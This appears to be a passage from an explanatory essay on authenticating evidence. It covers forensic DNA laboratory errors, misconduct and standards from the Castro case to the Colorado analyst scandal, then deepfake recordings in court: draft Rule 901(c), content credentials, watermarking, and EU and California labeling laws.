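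If the profiles match, the laboratory estimates how often a random person would match by coincidence. The National Research Council's *DNA Technology in Forensic Science* (1992) gives an example. At one site, the suspect has two versions of the DNA, which make up 30 percent and 70 percent of the versions in the population. The share of people with both is 2 × 0.3 × 0.7, or 0.42, because either parent could have supplied either version. At three other sites, the suspect's combinations have frequencies of 0.01, 0.32 and 0.02. Multiplying all four frequencies gives 0.000027, or about 1 in 37,000. The multiplication is valid only if the versions at different sites occur independently.

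The figure of 1 in 37,000 accounts for coincidental matches but not laboratory errors. If a laboratory wrongly reports a match in 1 of every 1,000 comparisons, an innocent suspect's chance of a reported match is about 1 in 970. Testing more DNA sites would barely lower that chance.

Contamination can occur before the police open the evidence kit. German police linked one unknown woman's DNA to about 40 crime scenes, including the murder of a police officer in Heilbronn in 2007. In 2009 they concluded that it came from a worker who had handled the cotton swabs at the factory. An international standard for DNA-free collection supplies followed in 2016. Analysts are most likely to misread a sample when it contains DNA from several people. When NIST gave 108 laboratories a deliberately difficult mixture in 2013, about two-thirds of them identified someone whose DNA was not in it as a possible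 contributor. An analyst can also delete or change measurements before a colleague reviews them, and a criminal can plant or fabricate a sample before the police collect it.

### What existed before Castro

Commercial laboratories began testing DNA for American criminal cases in late 1986, and the FBI followed in 1988. Defense lawyers rarely challenged the results at first, partly because experts were expensive, although laboratory mistakes were already on record. *Genetic Witness* (1990), a report by Congress's Office of Technology Assessment, describes a 1987 test in which California's crime laboratory directors sent 50 simulated samples to the three main commercial laboratories. Two of them each reported a false match that could have convicted an innocent person, apparently because they had mishandled samples. In a second test in 1988, one company again reported a false match.

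In November 1988 the FBI hosted the first meeting of a working group of 31 scientists from 16 American and Canadian forensic laboratories. According to SWGDAM, the group's successor, the first guidelines appeared in the April–July 1989 issue of the *Crime Laboratory Digest*. They covered training, records, evidence handling, validation of methods and yearly audits. They also called for open proficiency tests and blind ones, in which analysts don't know that a sample is a test. The guidelines were voluntary, as was the accreditation program that crime laboratory directors had run since 1981. By the end of 1988 that program had accredited about a fifth of the country's crime laboratories.

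Peter Neufeld and Barry Scheck, the lawyers who would lead the Castro challenge, were at another meeting that November, at Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory on Long Island. The Banbury Center's *DNA Technology and Forensic Science* (2017) describes how they discussed the evidence there with scientists, including the geneticist Eric Lander. The list of participants also includes two Office of Technology Assessment employees who later worked on *Genetic Witness*, so Congress's advisers were probably interested in the subject before the Castro hearing.

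### The Castro hearing

Someone stabbed Vilma Ponce and her two-year-old daughter to death in the Bronx in February 1987. Police found what looked like blood on Castro's watch, and he said it was his own. The commercial laboratory Lifecodes reported that the blood matched Ponce's. Lifecodes put the odds against a coincidental match at 100 million to one, according to The Scientist's *DNA Forensic Testing Industry Faces Challenge to Credibility*.

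Judge Gerald Sheindlin's opinion in *People v. Castro* describes a 12-week hearing with about 5,000 pages of transcript. Sheindlin asked whether scientists accepted the theory of DNA identification, whether reliable techniques existed, and whether the laboratory, Lifecodes, had applied them properly to this evidence. Some courts left the last question to the jury, but Sheindlin thought the evidence would impress jurors so strongly that a judge should examine the laboratory's work first.

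He found that scientists accepted both the theory and the techniques, but that Lifecodes had not applied the techniques properly. At one site on the DNA, Ponce's sample showed three bands and the sample from the watch showed five. If the two extra bands were human DNA, the blood was not hers. Lifecodes attributed them to bacteria without further testing, although its own tests for bacterial DNA showed nothing in those positions. It also used a contaminated probe (the piece of radioactive DNA that makes bands visible), and it tried to determine whether the blood came from a man or a woman without male and female samples for comparison.

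Lifecodes had also used one rule to decide whether two bands matched and another to count how common such bands were in the population. If the rule for matching is looser than the rule for counting, a match looks rarer than it is. Sheindlin concluded that scientists would not generally accept the population frequencies Lifecodes had reported.

Expert witnesses from both sides largely settled the matter by meeting outside the courtroom and writing a joint statement on the flaws in the analysis. Two prosecution witnesses returned to testify for the defense that the results at the disputed site were inconclusive. In August 1989 Sheindlin barred the evidence of a match but allowed the evidence that the blood was not Castro's. Castro pleaded guilty later that year and admitted that the blood was Ponce's, so Lifecodes had been right about the match even though its analysis could not support it.

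Sheindlin suggested that in later cases the side offering DNA evidence hand over the films, laboratory notebooks, quality control tests, matching rule, population data and chain of custody documents, along with a statement of any contamination or error. Under this procedure, the test result as well as the sample would need a documented provenance. Sheindlin was a trial judge, so other courts could ignore the suggestion, but the U.S. Department of Justice's *Principles of Forensic DNA for Officers of the Court* credits the case with prompting the first of many such hearings across the country.

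Excluding evidence works somewhat like a liability rule. Before 1989, a laboratory's poor work mainly harmed defendants, who had no say in how the laboratory operated. After Castro, prosecutors could lose evidence they were counting on, which gave them a reason to choose careful laboratories and gave laboratories a reason to be careful. This raises s in the break-even formula.

### From guidelines to federal standards

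Although the working group had no power to enforce its guidelines, they became a test of admissibility within months. In November 1989, the Minnesota Supreme Court cited them as a measure of reliability in State v. Schwartz and ruled against admitting a commercial laboratory's results.

Lander complained in June 1989 that a laboratory diagnosing strep throat had to meet higher standards than one whose work could put a defendant on death row, according to BioWorld. The Office of Technology Assessment found in July 1990 that DNA tests were reliable when skilled people performed them properly, and it called for standards without delay. By then courts in 38 states had admitted DNA evidence in at least 185 cases, and no state licensed its crime laboratories. Scientists and officials disagreed about who should write the standards. The FBI's critics objected that it had an interest in the outcome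 because it investigates crimes, and that people could join its working group only by invitation. Its defenders argued that forensic scientists knew the practical problems best.

After calls for an inquiry in the summer of 1989, the National Research Council formed a committee to study DNA evidence. In 1992 the committee recommended written protocols, objective rules for declaring a match and a national expert committee to evaluate new methods, but the dispute continued. Thompson (1993), in *Evaluating the Admissibility of New Genetic Identification Tests*, listed ten appellate and nine trial-court decisions that excluded DNA evidence, and described a conflict so bitter that participants called it a war. Supporters of the tests accused a few scientists of exaggerating the flaws while earning large fees as witnesses. Critics accused the laboratories of bringing the technology to court before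 they validated it.

The critics were largely right about laboratory practice, and even the prosecution's experts in Castro came to agree with them. They were less successful on statistics. Some geneticists feared that multiplying frequencies would exaggerate a profile's rarity if certain versions were common within an ethnic subgroup. In response, the 1992 committee proposed a temporary rule, the "interim ceiling principle", which told laboratories to use the highest frequency of each version found in any major racial group, or 10 percent if that was higher. For a four-site profile with eight different versions, each with a frequency of 3 percent, ordinary multiplication gives 1 in 95 billion and the ceiling rule gives 1 in 6 million.

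Many geneticists thought the rule was arbitrary. In 1994, Lander and his former opponent, the FBI scientist Bruce Budowle, declared the dispute over. The National Research Council's *The Evaluation of Forensic DNA Evidence* (1996) replaced the ceiling with ordinary multiplication and a small correction for subgroups. It also recommended dividing samples so that a second laboratory could repeat the test. Either figure in the example would persuade most juries, and laboratory mistakes were far more common than 1 in 6 million, so retesting probably did more to protect innocent defendants than the choice of formula.

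The DNA Identification Act of 1994 made the working group's guidelines the national standards until the FBI issued its own in October 1998. Congress left the final decision with the FBI, despite critics' objections in 1990, but added an outside advisory board. In April 1999, the FBI added separate standards for laboratories that build offender databases, according to its *Quality Assurance* page. The board urged laboratories to seek accreditation "with all deliberate speed", in a text reprinted by the DOJ Office of the Inspector General. Federal standards came almost ten years after the working group's first meeting.

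### Houston and the Texas commission

In November 2002, four years after the FBI issued its standards, a local television station broadcast an investigation of the DNA work at Houston's police laboratory. An outside audit followed in December, and Houston had to close the laboratory's DNA section within a week. Bromwich notes in *Lessons Learned from the Investigation of the HPD Crime Lab* that this was the section's first outside audit. The FBI's standards required a second agency to take part in an audit every two years, but laboratories largely certified their own compliance.

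A new test cleared Josiah Sutton, whom a jury had convicted of rape partly on the laboratory's evidence. The Death Penalty Information Center's *Texas Review Finds Severe and Pervasive Problems in DNA Testing* (2006) reports that the authorities reviewed almost 400 convictions and that two men had left prison by then. In one case, the laboratory omitted reliable results that might have helped the suspect and reported that the DNA implicated him.

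Michael Bromwich, a former inspector general of the Justice Department, led a two-year, $5.3 million independent investigation of the Houston lab. His final report recommended new tests in at least 413 cases involving blood typing, an older technique (Innocence Project, *New tests urged in audit of Houston lab*, 2007). The investigation didn't determine how many people the errors had sent to prison, and Bromwich said that someone still needed to find out whether the flawed work had affected the outcome of each case (Innocence Project, *Houston lab probe leads to more questions*). The full cost was therefore higher than $5.3 million, and nobody has calculated it.

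In 2003 Texas passed a law generally barring evidence from unaccredited laboratories, starting in 2005. It then created the Texas Forensic Science Commission to investigate complaints of negligence and misconduct. Federal money was probably another motive, since a 2004 act of Congress required applicants for certain forensic grants to have an independent body for such investigations. The same act required accreditation for laboratories that contribute to the national DNA database. In 2013 Texas made it easier for prisoners to challenge convictions based on discredited science. Two years later it put the commission in charge of accreditation and required forensic analysts to be licensed, starting in 2019.

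By 2007 the Houston laboratory was accredited, but accreditation did not prevent failures elsewhere in Texas. In 2016 an audit by the commission found that the accredited Austin police laboratory had been using a scientifically unsound method to interpret DNA results. The city closed the laboratory's DNA section.

### The Colorado analyst

Yvonne "Missy" Woods, an analyst at the Colorado Bureau of Investigation for 29 years, altered data in at least 1,045 cases. According to the bureau's *Report of Investigation* (2024), an intern discovered the problem in September 2023 after noticing an anomaly in Woods's old data during a study of whether certain swabs in sexual assault kits were worth testing.

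Woods left out results, deleted and changed data to hide what she had done, and failed to document tests, according to KSL's *Colorado crime lab scientist accused of tainting DNA data*. The bureau did not find that she had invented matches. Prosecutors said she wanted to finish tests faster. In some sexual assault cases, she removed measurements that showed a trace of a man's DNA, so she did not have to analyze it. This probably helped guilty people more often than it harmed innocent ones, but it could have hidden evidence that another man was responsible. In 2025 a judge threw out a 2012 murder conviction in which her testing had been part of the evidence.

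Woods pleaded guilty in June 2026 to cybercrime, perjury, forgery and attempting to influence a public servant. Shelly Bradbury of the Denver Post reports that prosecutors dropped the other 98 counts. In September a judge sentenced her to 10 years in prison, according to FOX 5 New York's *Colorado crime analyst sentenced to 10 years for manipulating DNA* (2026).

Colorado Public Radio's *CBI internal investigation found former scientist manipulated lab results* (2024) cites state budget documents that put the bureau's cost at almost $7.5 million, or about $7,200 for each of the 1,045 cases. The Colorado Office of the State Public Defender and the agency that pays private defense lawyers asked for a further $2 million to defend the people affected in the 2026–27 budget year alone. In 2025 Colorado passed a law that requires laboratory employees to report suspected misconduct and gives affected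 defendants a way to learn of it and challenge their convictions.

Some colleagues had been suspicious of her for years. Westword's *Colorado Legal System Prepares to Untie Knot Created by Disgraced CBI Analyst* reports that they knew her as a "star analyst" who handled an unusually large number of cases. After a complaint in 2018, the laboratory took her off casework but later let her return. A laboratory with a backlog has an incentive not to question an analyst's unusual speed.

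### Planted blood and manufactured DNA

Criminals have also forged DNA evidence, though rarely. The English murder investigation that first used DNA to identify a killer almost failed because of a substituted blood sample. In 1987 police in Leicestershire collected samples from 3,653 men and boys to find the man who had raped and killed two girls. According to the Office of Technology Assessment, Colin Pitchfork persuaded a coworker to give blood in his name using a falsified identity card. Police caught Pitchfork because the coworker told other people about the substitution.

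John Schneeberger, a Canadian physician, used a more elaborate method. In 1992 a patient in Kipling, Saskatchewan, accused him of drugging and raping her. Two tests, the second in 1993, found that his blood did not match the semen from the attack, because he had inserted a thin rubber tube of another man's blood into his arm and the samples came from the tube. The patient hired a private detective, who took a lip balm from Schneeberger's car, and the DNA on it matched. Police still did not charge him until his stepdaughter also accused him in 1997. This time they took hair and a mouth swab as well as blood. A court convicted him in 1999 and sentenced him to six years.

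The laboratory correctly analyzed the blood it was given, but the blood was from the wrong man, so higher laboratory standards would not have helped. Sampling two kinds of tissue at the start, in 1992, would have exposed the trick at almost no cost.

In 2009 Dan Frumkin and colleagues at Nucleix, an Israeli company, showed that a forger could make DNA evidence without a sample of the victim's or suspect's blood. *Authentication of Forensic DNA Samples*, their paper, concludes that anyone with basic equipment and know-how could make almost unlimited amounts of DNA with any profile. They demonstrated two methods. In the first, they spun a woman's blood in a centrifuge to remove the white cells, which contain her DNA, and kept the red cells, which have none. They then added DNA copied from a man's hair. A leading forensic laboratory analyzed the blood and noticed nothing wrong, according to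 Discover's *Think DNA Evidence Can't Be Faked?*

The second method needs only a profile, such as one from a police database. American profiles then covered 13 sites, and Frumkin estimated that a library of 425 DNA fragments would contain enough versions of those sites to assemble any profile.

Nucleix offered a test to detect artificial DNA. Cells attach small chemical tags called methyl groups to some stretches of DNA but not others. Laboratory copying doesn't reproduce the tags, so artificial DNA has none. The test examines several stretches that normally have tags and several that don't, and it correctly distinguished natural from artificial DNA in samples from blood, saliva and touched surfaces. Frumkin and Wasserstrom (2010) argued in *Integration of DNA Authentication Into the Forensic Procedure* that standard forensic procedure was incomplete without the test.

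Crime laboratories do not appear to have adopted the test for routine use, and the FBI's standards don't require it. This is probably partly because there is no well-known case of a criminal using manufactured DNA, so L, the loss from forgery, looks close to zero. The test would add cost and use up part of a sample that may be tiny. It also wouldn't catch a suspect who used Schneeberger's method or someone who left another person's cigarette butt at a crime scene, because the DNA in both cases is natural. Planting a cigarette butt is also much easier than manufacturing DNA. The people recommending the test worked for Nucleix, the company that hoped to sell it. Nucleix later turned to cancer tests, which use the same chemistry.

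The test could still be useful when a defendant has some evidence of fabrication. Laboratories could keep it ready for those cases, much as draft Federal Rule of Evidence 901(c) would require extra proof of a recording only after a credible challenge. Laboratories would need to validate the method in advance and save part of each sample.

### Current standards and the limits of accreditation

According to ISHI's *2025 FBI QAS*, the July 2025 version of the FBI standards changed the rules on staff qualifications, validation and audits, and added two standards for rapid DNA. A rapid DNA machine produces a profile in about two hours with little human involvement. Forensic Magazine's *Rapid DNA Evidence Coming to CODIS* reports that laboratories can now search the national database with rapid profiles from crime scene evidence. Automation gives an analyst fewer chances to change results, but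 the machine uses up part of the sample, which can leave too little for a second test.

The scandals in Houston and Colorado suggest that accreditation is better at catching incompetence than dishonesty. Houston's laboratory had no accreditation and no outside audits, and an audit exposed its problems within days. Colorado's laboratory was accredited, but its auditors missed Woods's misconduct for years. Auditors mainly check whether a laboratory has sound procedures and follows them in a sample of files. A second analyst reviews every case but sees only the data the first analyst provides, so neither check is likely to reveal a deleted measurement. The FBI's standards require analysts to take outside proficiency tests twice a year, but analysts who know which samples are tests can take extra care with them.

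Supporters of accreditation can reply that the records it requires let investigators reconstruct what Woods had done. Investigators identified the affected cases because much of the original data had survived. Without those records, the state might have had to treat all her work as suspect.

Courtroom challenges, like audits, depend on the records being genuine. In Castro, defense experts could find the flaws because the laboratory's own films showed them. An expert who receives an altered file has the same problem as the second analyst. Most defendants also plead guilty before any hearing, and public defenders can't afford a 12-week challenge in every case.

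Blind tests are better suited to catching someone who cuts corners, because the analyst treats the test like any other case. Suppose an analyst alters one case in ten, and a blind test reveals the alteration whenever it falls on one of those cases. With four blind tests a year, the chance of catching the analyst is 34 percent (1 − 0.9⁴) within one year and 88 percent within five. Woods cut corners like this for at least 15 years.

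By 1990, Britain was already inserting blind DNA tests into real casework, as does the independent agency that took over Houston's laboratory in 2014. Realistic fake cases take time to make, and the police must cooperate by submitting them. The 1994 act called for a study of a national blind testing program, but the panel that did the study recommended postponing the program. The FBI's standards still don't require blind tests, although the working group's voluntary guidelines called for them in 1989. A laboratory could also adapt the certificate logs used in software by having its instruments send every measurement to a record that analysts cannot edit. A reviewer could then detect a value deleted from the case file by comparing the file with that record.

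## Fabricated recordings: content credentials and a court rule held in reserve

A defendant who disputes a DNA result can demand the measurements behind it, but someone who disputes a phone video often gets only the file. That mattered less when faking a convincing video took skill and money. Generative AI, which produces new images, sound or text on request, has made it easy and cheap. The federal courts have drafted a rule in response but have not adopted it. Technology companies have begun attaching a signed history to files when a camera or an AI model produces them.

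### The low bar of Rule 901

Under Rule 901 of the Federal Rules of Evidence, a party who offers a recording needs only enough evidence for a reasonable jury to find it genuine. Testimony from a witness who recognizes the people or voices is usually enough. The judge need not believe that the recording is genuine, and the jury makes the final decision.

The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026), a group of judges, lawyers and officials that proposes changes to the rules, collected recent cases for its May meeting. In one of them, Burnley v. Valentin, the parties to a settlement argued over a recorded phone call, which the defendant called a deepfake (a realistic fake made with AI). A federal court in Virginia held a hearing and accepted the recording because a witness knew the defendant's voice, though a good imitation would have fooled the same witness.

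*Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules* (Furman, 2026) sets out draft Rule 901(c), which would add two steps. The challenger would first have to present evidence from which a reasonable person could find that generative AI fabricated the item, in whole or in part. The party offering the item would then have to convince the judge that it is more likely than not authentic. According to the draft's explanatory note, a witness who recognizes the voice on a recording would not ordinarily meet this higher standard.

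Suppose a landlord sues a tenant and offers a voicemail containing a threat. If the tenant merely says that AI made it, the old rule applies. If the tenant produces phone company records showing no call that day, the landlord has to persuade the judge that the voicemail is real, perhaps by handing over the phone that received it. Even if the judge admits the voicemail, the tenant can still tell the jury that it is fake.

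At the May meeting Elizabeth Shapiro, who represents the Justice Department on the committee, asked how a challenger could take the first step if nobody can detect these fakes. Daniel Capra, the law professor who drafts the committee's rules, conceded the difficulty but said that other signs could be enough, such as the device a file came from. He later proposed eight signs, which Brinsa (2026) summarizes in *Proof Is Becoming a Subscription*. They include odd or missing metadata (data stored in the file, such as the time and device model), a missing original file and gaps in the chain of custody. Brinsa points out that at most two of the eight concern anything a person could see or hear in the recording. The draft therefore depends mostly on provenance.

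Metadata helped expose a fake in a California housing case, Mendones v. Cushman & Wakefield. The plaintiffs submitted videos of a witness who spoke in a monotone and whose mouth did not match the words. One video's metadata listed an iPhone 6 as the recording device, but the plaintiffs' account required an iPhone 15 or newer. The judge dismissed the suit as a penalty. She remained suspicious of other exhibits but said the court lacked the time, funding or expertise to test them.

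Detection software is a poor substitute for provenance. Suppose a program catches 90 percent of fakes and wrongly flags 5 percent of genuine recordings. If it examines 1,000 recordings, 20 of them fake, it flags 18 fakes and 49 genuine recordings, so nearly three-quarters of its alarms are false. Real programs also do worse on compressed files and on fakes from AI models not represented in their training data.

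### Why the committee waited

Paul Grimm, a retired federal judge, and Maura Grossman, a professor, proposed the first version of Rule 901(c) in 2024. Grimm argued in Law360's *Courts' 'Wait And See' On Deepfake Rule Gets Mixed Reviews* that fake evidence was not new, but that more people than ever could make it well. The committee rewrote their proposal and in 2025 declined to publish it for comment. According to UIC Law Library's *A Deepfake Evidentiary Rule (Just in Case)*, the committee kept the text ready for quick use if problems arose.

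It made the same choice in May 2026, mainly because few courts had faced the problem. In January the Federal Judicial Center, the courts' research agency, had surveyed federal trial judges, and 931 of them, or 45 percent, responded. Only 15 had faced a claim that a recording or photograph was a deepfake, and 10 of them had faced just one. If the judges who didn't respond had similar experience, about 33 judges in total would have faced such a claim in two years.

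The survey is weak evidence of how many fakes reach the courts. It counts challenges, some of them presumably to genuine recordings, and misses every fake that nobody questioned. It also leaves out state courts, which handle family disputes. Among judges who had never had a deepfake challenge, 55 percent wanted the rules changed, compared with 5 of the 15 who had. The difference could mean that the problem is manageable in practice, but 15 judges is a very small group. Even if they were as likely as the others to want a change, 5 or fewer of them would do so about 8 percent of the time.

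One judge's response described a case in which an informant in Texas gave the federal government false audiovisual evidence, which led to the indictment of an innocent person. Prosecutors later had the case dismissed without explaining why on the docket, and no court ruled on the evidence. The informant pleaded guilty to obstruction of justice, and the details came out in open court at the sentencing in January 2026.

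Nobody has established that AI made the false evidence. Even if it did, draft Rule 901(c) would not have prevented the indictment, because the authentication rules don't apply to grand juries. The rule might have helped at a trial, but only if the defense could find evidence of fabrication. The case supports the claim that fakes can go uncounted more than the claim that this rule would stop them.

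Committee members who preferred to wait said that courts have always dealt with forgeries, that offering one is a crime, and that real cases would lead to a better rule. Shapiro feared the rule would encourage deepfake claims, delay trials and force the government to hire experts routinely. The federal public defender on the committee wanted to publish the draft, and so did Capra, who thought judges would learn to spot fakes because they see many cases, while jurors see only one.

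The slow process is a good reason to start early. A draft that the committee approved for publication in May 2026 could not have taken effect before December 1, 2028, about two and a half years later. Holding a finished text in reserve saves only drafting time, because the rule must still go through public comment, several more votes, approval by the Supreme Court and a waiting period in Congress. If fakes flooded the courts in early 2027 and the committee acted that spring, judges would probably apply the old standard until December 2029.

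Capra suggested publishing the draft at once and withdrawing it a year later if the cases had not come. This would have kept the option open with little downside. One member objected that the public expects the committee to publish a rule only when it is ready to propose one. But the committee had recently published another draft, Rule 707 on AI output offered without an expert, partly to find out whether anyone needed it.

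The committee instead arranged a symposium for its fall meeting. According to LCJ's *Suggested Topics and Questions for Consideration by the Advisory Committee*, the symposium was meant to evaluate whether the two AI drafts were necessary and, if so, how to make them workable. In Boston on October 15, Shira Anderson, a policy lawyer at OpenAI, said she did not believe that a scientific method for detecting AI images would exist in the future. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Warns Courts May Have No Reliable Way to Spot AI Deepfake Evidence* (2026) reported her company's warning alongside the figure of 15 judges. Anderson also works on labeling systems for AI content, so she has a professional interest in this alternative to detection, though the warning does not reflect well on OpenAI.

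The meeting does not appear to have advanced the draft. Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* describes officials as "inching toward mothballing" the AI project. It cites worries about burdens on litigators and the difficulty of defining AI.

The argument for leaving the rules alone depends on the assumption that judges and jurors can tell real recordings from fake ones, or at least know when they can't. Henry Zhuhao Wang and two colleagues question this assumption in a forthcoming law review article, according to Legal Theory Blog's *Wang, Cerrone & Sevier on the Authentication Illusion* (2026).

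### The liar's dividend

Deepfakes also help people who want to deny that genuine recordings are real. The law professors Bobby Chesney and Danielle Citron named this advantage the "liar's dividend". It grows as people hear more about fakes, much as press coverage can lower confidence in banknotes even when there are few counterfeits.

Falsely claiming that a recording was fabricated takes less work than answering the claim. A man suing over a confrontation with casino security in Las Vegas claimed that someone had inserted fake speech into the footage, and pointed to a 2.44-second "jolt" in the video. The judge rejected the claim in 2026, but only after viewing the footage and receiving a police declaration and a forensic analyst's report.

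In February 2026 New York's highest court took a more skeptical approach to recordings. It ruled 4 to 3 in a family court case that nobody had properly authenticated videos that appeared to show the sexual abuse of a child. The majority noted that one person who had held the videos was technically skilled. It also gave little weight to the match between the furniture in the videos and the real room, because forgers often start from real footage. The dissenters feared that any litigant could now allege a deepfake and make the other side disprove it. One of them cited the draft federal rule as a better approach, since a bare accusation has no effect under it.

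Canadian judges have received similar advice without a new rule. *What the Canadian Judicial Council Says About AI and Deepfake Evidence* (Lee, 2026) describes guidance that they should neither accept a deepfake claim merely because the technology exists nor dismiss it without consideration. It cites an Ontario court that rejected unsupported claims about police body camera footage.

The law professor Edward Cheng thinks American courts don't need a new rule either, because jurors will learn to trust a video only as much as the witness who vouches for it. He may be right in the long run, but Capra replied that fakes would fool many jurors in the meantime. General distrust of recordings would also do the most harm to people whose best evidence is a genuine one.

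### Signing a recording at its source

The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), which Adobe, Microsoft, the BBC and others founded in 2021, publishes a standard for attaching a signed history to a file. The coalition calls this history "content credentials", and it uses the same kind of digital signature as a software update:

1. When a camera takes a picture, it computes the picture's fingerprint.
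2. It records facts such as the device model and the time. An AI image generator records that AI made the picture.
3. It combines the fingerprint and the recorded facts into a claim, signs the claim, and attaches the claim, the signature and a certificate to the file.
4. An editing program that supports the standard keeps this record and adds a signed entry listing the changes.
5. A viewer's software checks all of this as a device checks an update.

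If someone alters the picture with a program that doesn't support the standard, the fingerprint no longer matches. A valid credential shows which device or company signed the file and what the signer recorded about it, but not whether the scene was staged.

A watermark puts the signal into the picture, so it can survive if someone removes the attached record. In a classic method, a secret key assigns +1 or −1 to every pixel, and the software changes each pixel's brightness by that amount. On a scale of 0 to 255, the change is too small to see. To detect the mark, a program with the key multiplies each pixel by its assigned number and adds up the results.

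Suppose a picture has a million pixels whose brightness typically differs from the average by 50. Without the mark, the positive and negative terms mostly cancel, leaving a total of around 50,000 above or below zero. The mark adds 1 million, 20 times as much, so a total that large almost certainly means the mark is present. If someone crops the picture to 10,000 pixels, the mark adds only 10,000, twice the typical chance total of 5,000, which is much weaker evidence. Newer systems, such as Google's SynthID, use neural networks trained to add marks that better survive cropping and compression.

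### How people strip and misuse the marks

Credentials are easy to lose. A screenshot creates a new file without them, and many websites discard them when a user uploads a picture. In October 2025 The Washington Post uploaded an AI video with credentials to eight platforms, and only YouTube told viewers in any way that the video wasn't real.

Visible marks are no sturdier. OpenAI's video generator Sora stamped a moving logo on its videos, and other companies soon offered free tools to remove it. NewsGuard, a company that tracks false information, removed the logo from 20 Sora videos and asked three chatbots whether AI had made them. The chatbots failed 78 to 95 percent of the time, and OpenAI's own ChatGPT failed 92.5 percent.

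A determined forger has other ways around content credentials and watermarks. Anyone can run a freely downloadable image generator with the marking step switched off. A forger can also display a fake on a good screen and photograph it with a camera that signs its pictures, which gives the new photograph a genuine credential. Researchers have shown that an attacker can sometimes add an AI watermark to a genuine photograph, which would give a liar technical evidence for calling it fake.

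In September 2025 Nikon withdrew the certificates for its new signing service after a photographer found that the Z6III camera would sign an image it had not taken. The trick used the camera's multiple-exposure function to combine an outside image with a new shot and, as at Red Hat in 2008, did not require stealing a key.

Signing genuine recordings is therefore more useful to a court than marking fakes. A forger can often remove a label that identifies a recording as AI-made, but obtaining a camera's signature is harder. A missing signature will mean little, however, until most genuine recordings have one. Leica, Sony, Nikon and Canon have joined the effort, but most photographs submitted as evidence still carried no provenance data, according to an article that the rules committee reprinted in 2026.

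### What the laws require

The European Union's AI Act and a California law both require AI companies to mark what their systems produce. California's law later extends to websites and cameras.

| From | Who must act | Main duty |
|---|---|---|
| August 2, 2026 | Providers of new generative AI systems in the EU | Mark output so that software can recognize it as artificial |
| August 2, 2026 | Generative AI providers with over a million monthly users, under California law | Embed hidden data about the origin of images, video and audio, and offer a free detection tool |
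| December 2, 2026 | Providers of systems already on the EU market | Meet the same marking duty as new systems |
| January 1, 2027 | Large online platforms, under California law | Show users any standard provenance data, and not knowingly strip it |
| January 1, 2028 | Makers of new cameras, phones and recorders, under California law | Let users embed origin data in what they record |

Article 50 of the AI Act, which contains the EU duties, also requires people and companies that use AI to make a deepfake to disclose it. The duty is lighter for obviously artistic or satirical work. EU lawmakers agreed in May 2026 on the later date for existing systems. Fines under Article 50 reach €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide revenue, whichever is higher. California's penalty is $5,000 per violation, and each day counts as a separate violation.

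Article 50 doesn't name a technology. The European Commission had experts draft a voluntary code of practice to help companies comply. Their first draft, in December 2025, called for both a signed record and an invisible watermark because neither is reliable alone. The record is easier to remove, while the watermark can carry less information and is harder for outsiders to check. Each company also uses its own watermark, so a court might have to ask several companies about one picture.

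Neither law will stop a forger who uses a generator that doesn't mark its output. The laws may reduce casual deception, as the banknote check in Photoshop probably does. They also make it harder for platforms to throw away evidence of a file's origin.

### Privacy objections

A record that proves where a video came from can also identify the person who filmed it. Human rights groups such as WITNESS have warned that this could endanger people who record abuses by police or soldiers. The C2PA standard makes names and locations optional, but if a device signs every picture with the same certificate, someone could still link an anonymous picture to others from that device.

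Engineers can avoid much of this. Google's Pixel 10 phones, which appeared in 2025, use a new key and certificate for each picture, so the signatures don't link one picture to another. California bars the AI companies' detection tools from revealing personal data about a file's history. Both improve on the yellow tracking dots from color printers.

Another objection is that if judges or insurers treat unsigned video as suspicious, the owner of an old phone will have trouble being believed. Brinsa adds that courts will rely on records held by private companies, which gives those companies power over what a litigant can prove. The draft federal rule somewhat limits the first danger, because a missing signature alone should not be enough to show that AI fabricated an item.

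### What set off adoption

The companies designed content credentials in anticipation of realistic fakes. Adobe announced a forerunner of C2PA with The New York Times and Twitter in November 2019, about two years after the word "deepfake" appeared, when realistic fakes still took some skill to make. In July 2023, seven AI companies promised the White House they would develop ways to mark AI content, and Google introduced SynthID the next month. On January 15, 2024, OpenAI said it would add C2PA credentials to its images as part of its preparations for that year's elections.

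A few days later, thousands of New Hampshire voters received calls in an AI imitation of President Biden's voice telling them not to vote in the primary. In February the Federal Communications Commission declared AI voices in unsolicited automated calls illegal without the recipient's consent. The calls were a major forgery by the definition used for banknotes, because they brought a public response. The main companies had committed themselves before the calls, so their adoption was early, although political pressure and the approaching EU law probably mattered as much as the forecast.

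Legal mandates seem more likely to bring credentials into general use. In the break-even formula, s is close to zero for a company that makes an image generator, because victims bear nearly all of the loss from a fake. A platform likewise loses little by discarding credentials. The laws give both a reason to act. Camera makers faced no comparable pressure before California's law, and few buyers choose a phone because its pictures would stand up in court.

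The rules committee had the same forecast and has been studying deepfakes since 2023, but it decided to wait for more cases. If California's deadline for cameras holds, new phones will have to offer signing from January 2028. Rule 901(c) could have taken effect eleven months later if the committee had published it in 2026.

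## What came first in each case

The technology companies and the federal rules committee made the same forecast about fabricated recordings, but only the companies acted on it, so something besides the forecast must affect when an institution invests. It could be a visible disaster, a shift in liability, or a scheduled redesign that makes changes cheaper.

The table gives dates for twelve decisions. "None" under "major forgery" means that no major forgery of the relevant kind came before the decision. A few entries give the date of first issue or release, because it is unclear when most items had the protection.

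| Case | First warning | Major forgery | Decision | General use (lead time) | Trigger | Who bore the loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Britain's £1 and £2 notes | Undated | 1797 | None; trial ended 1821 | Never | Forgery wave | Holders |
| Britain's threaded 10-shilling and £1 notes | 1939 | None | June 1939 | First issued March 1940 (9 months) | Forecast of enemy forgery | Holders |
| Britain's threaded £5 note | 1939 | 1942 | Autumn 1944 | First issued late 1945 (1 year) | German forgeries | Holders |
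| Australia's polymer notes | 1967 | 1966 | 1968 | 1996 (28 years) | Forged $10 notes | Holders |
| American security thread | 1983 | None | 1985–1990 | About 1993 (3–8 years) | Forecast about copiers | Holders |
| Euro counterfeiting rules | By 2000 | None | 2000–2001 | January 2002 (6–20 months) | Launch of a new currency | Holders |
| Britain's twelve-sided pound | Undated | Late 1990s | March 2014 | October 2017 (3.6 years) | Persistent forgery | Holders |
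| American chip cards | Undated | 2007 | August 2011 | About 2017 (6 years) | Liability shift | Card-issuing banks |
| Microsoft's Authenticode | 1996 | None | June 1996 | Released August 1996 (2 months) | Launch of ActiveX | Users |
| Public certificate logs | 2001 | 2011 | 2011–2015 | 2018 (3–7 years) | DigiNotar break-in | Website visitors |
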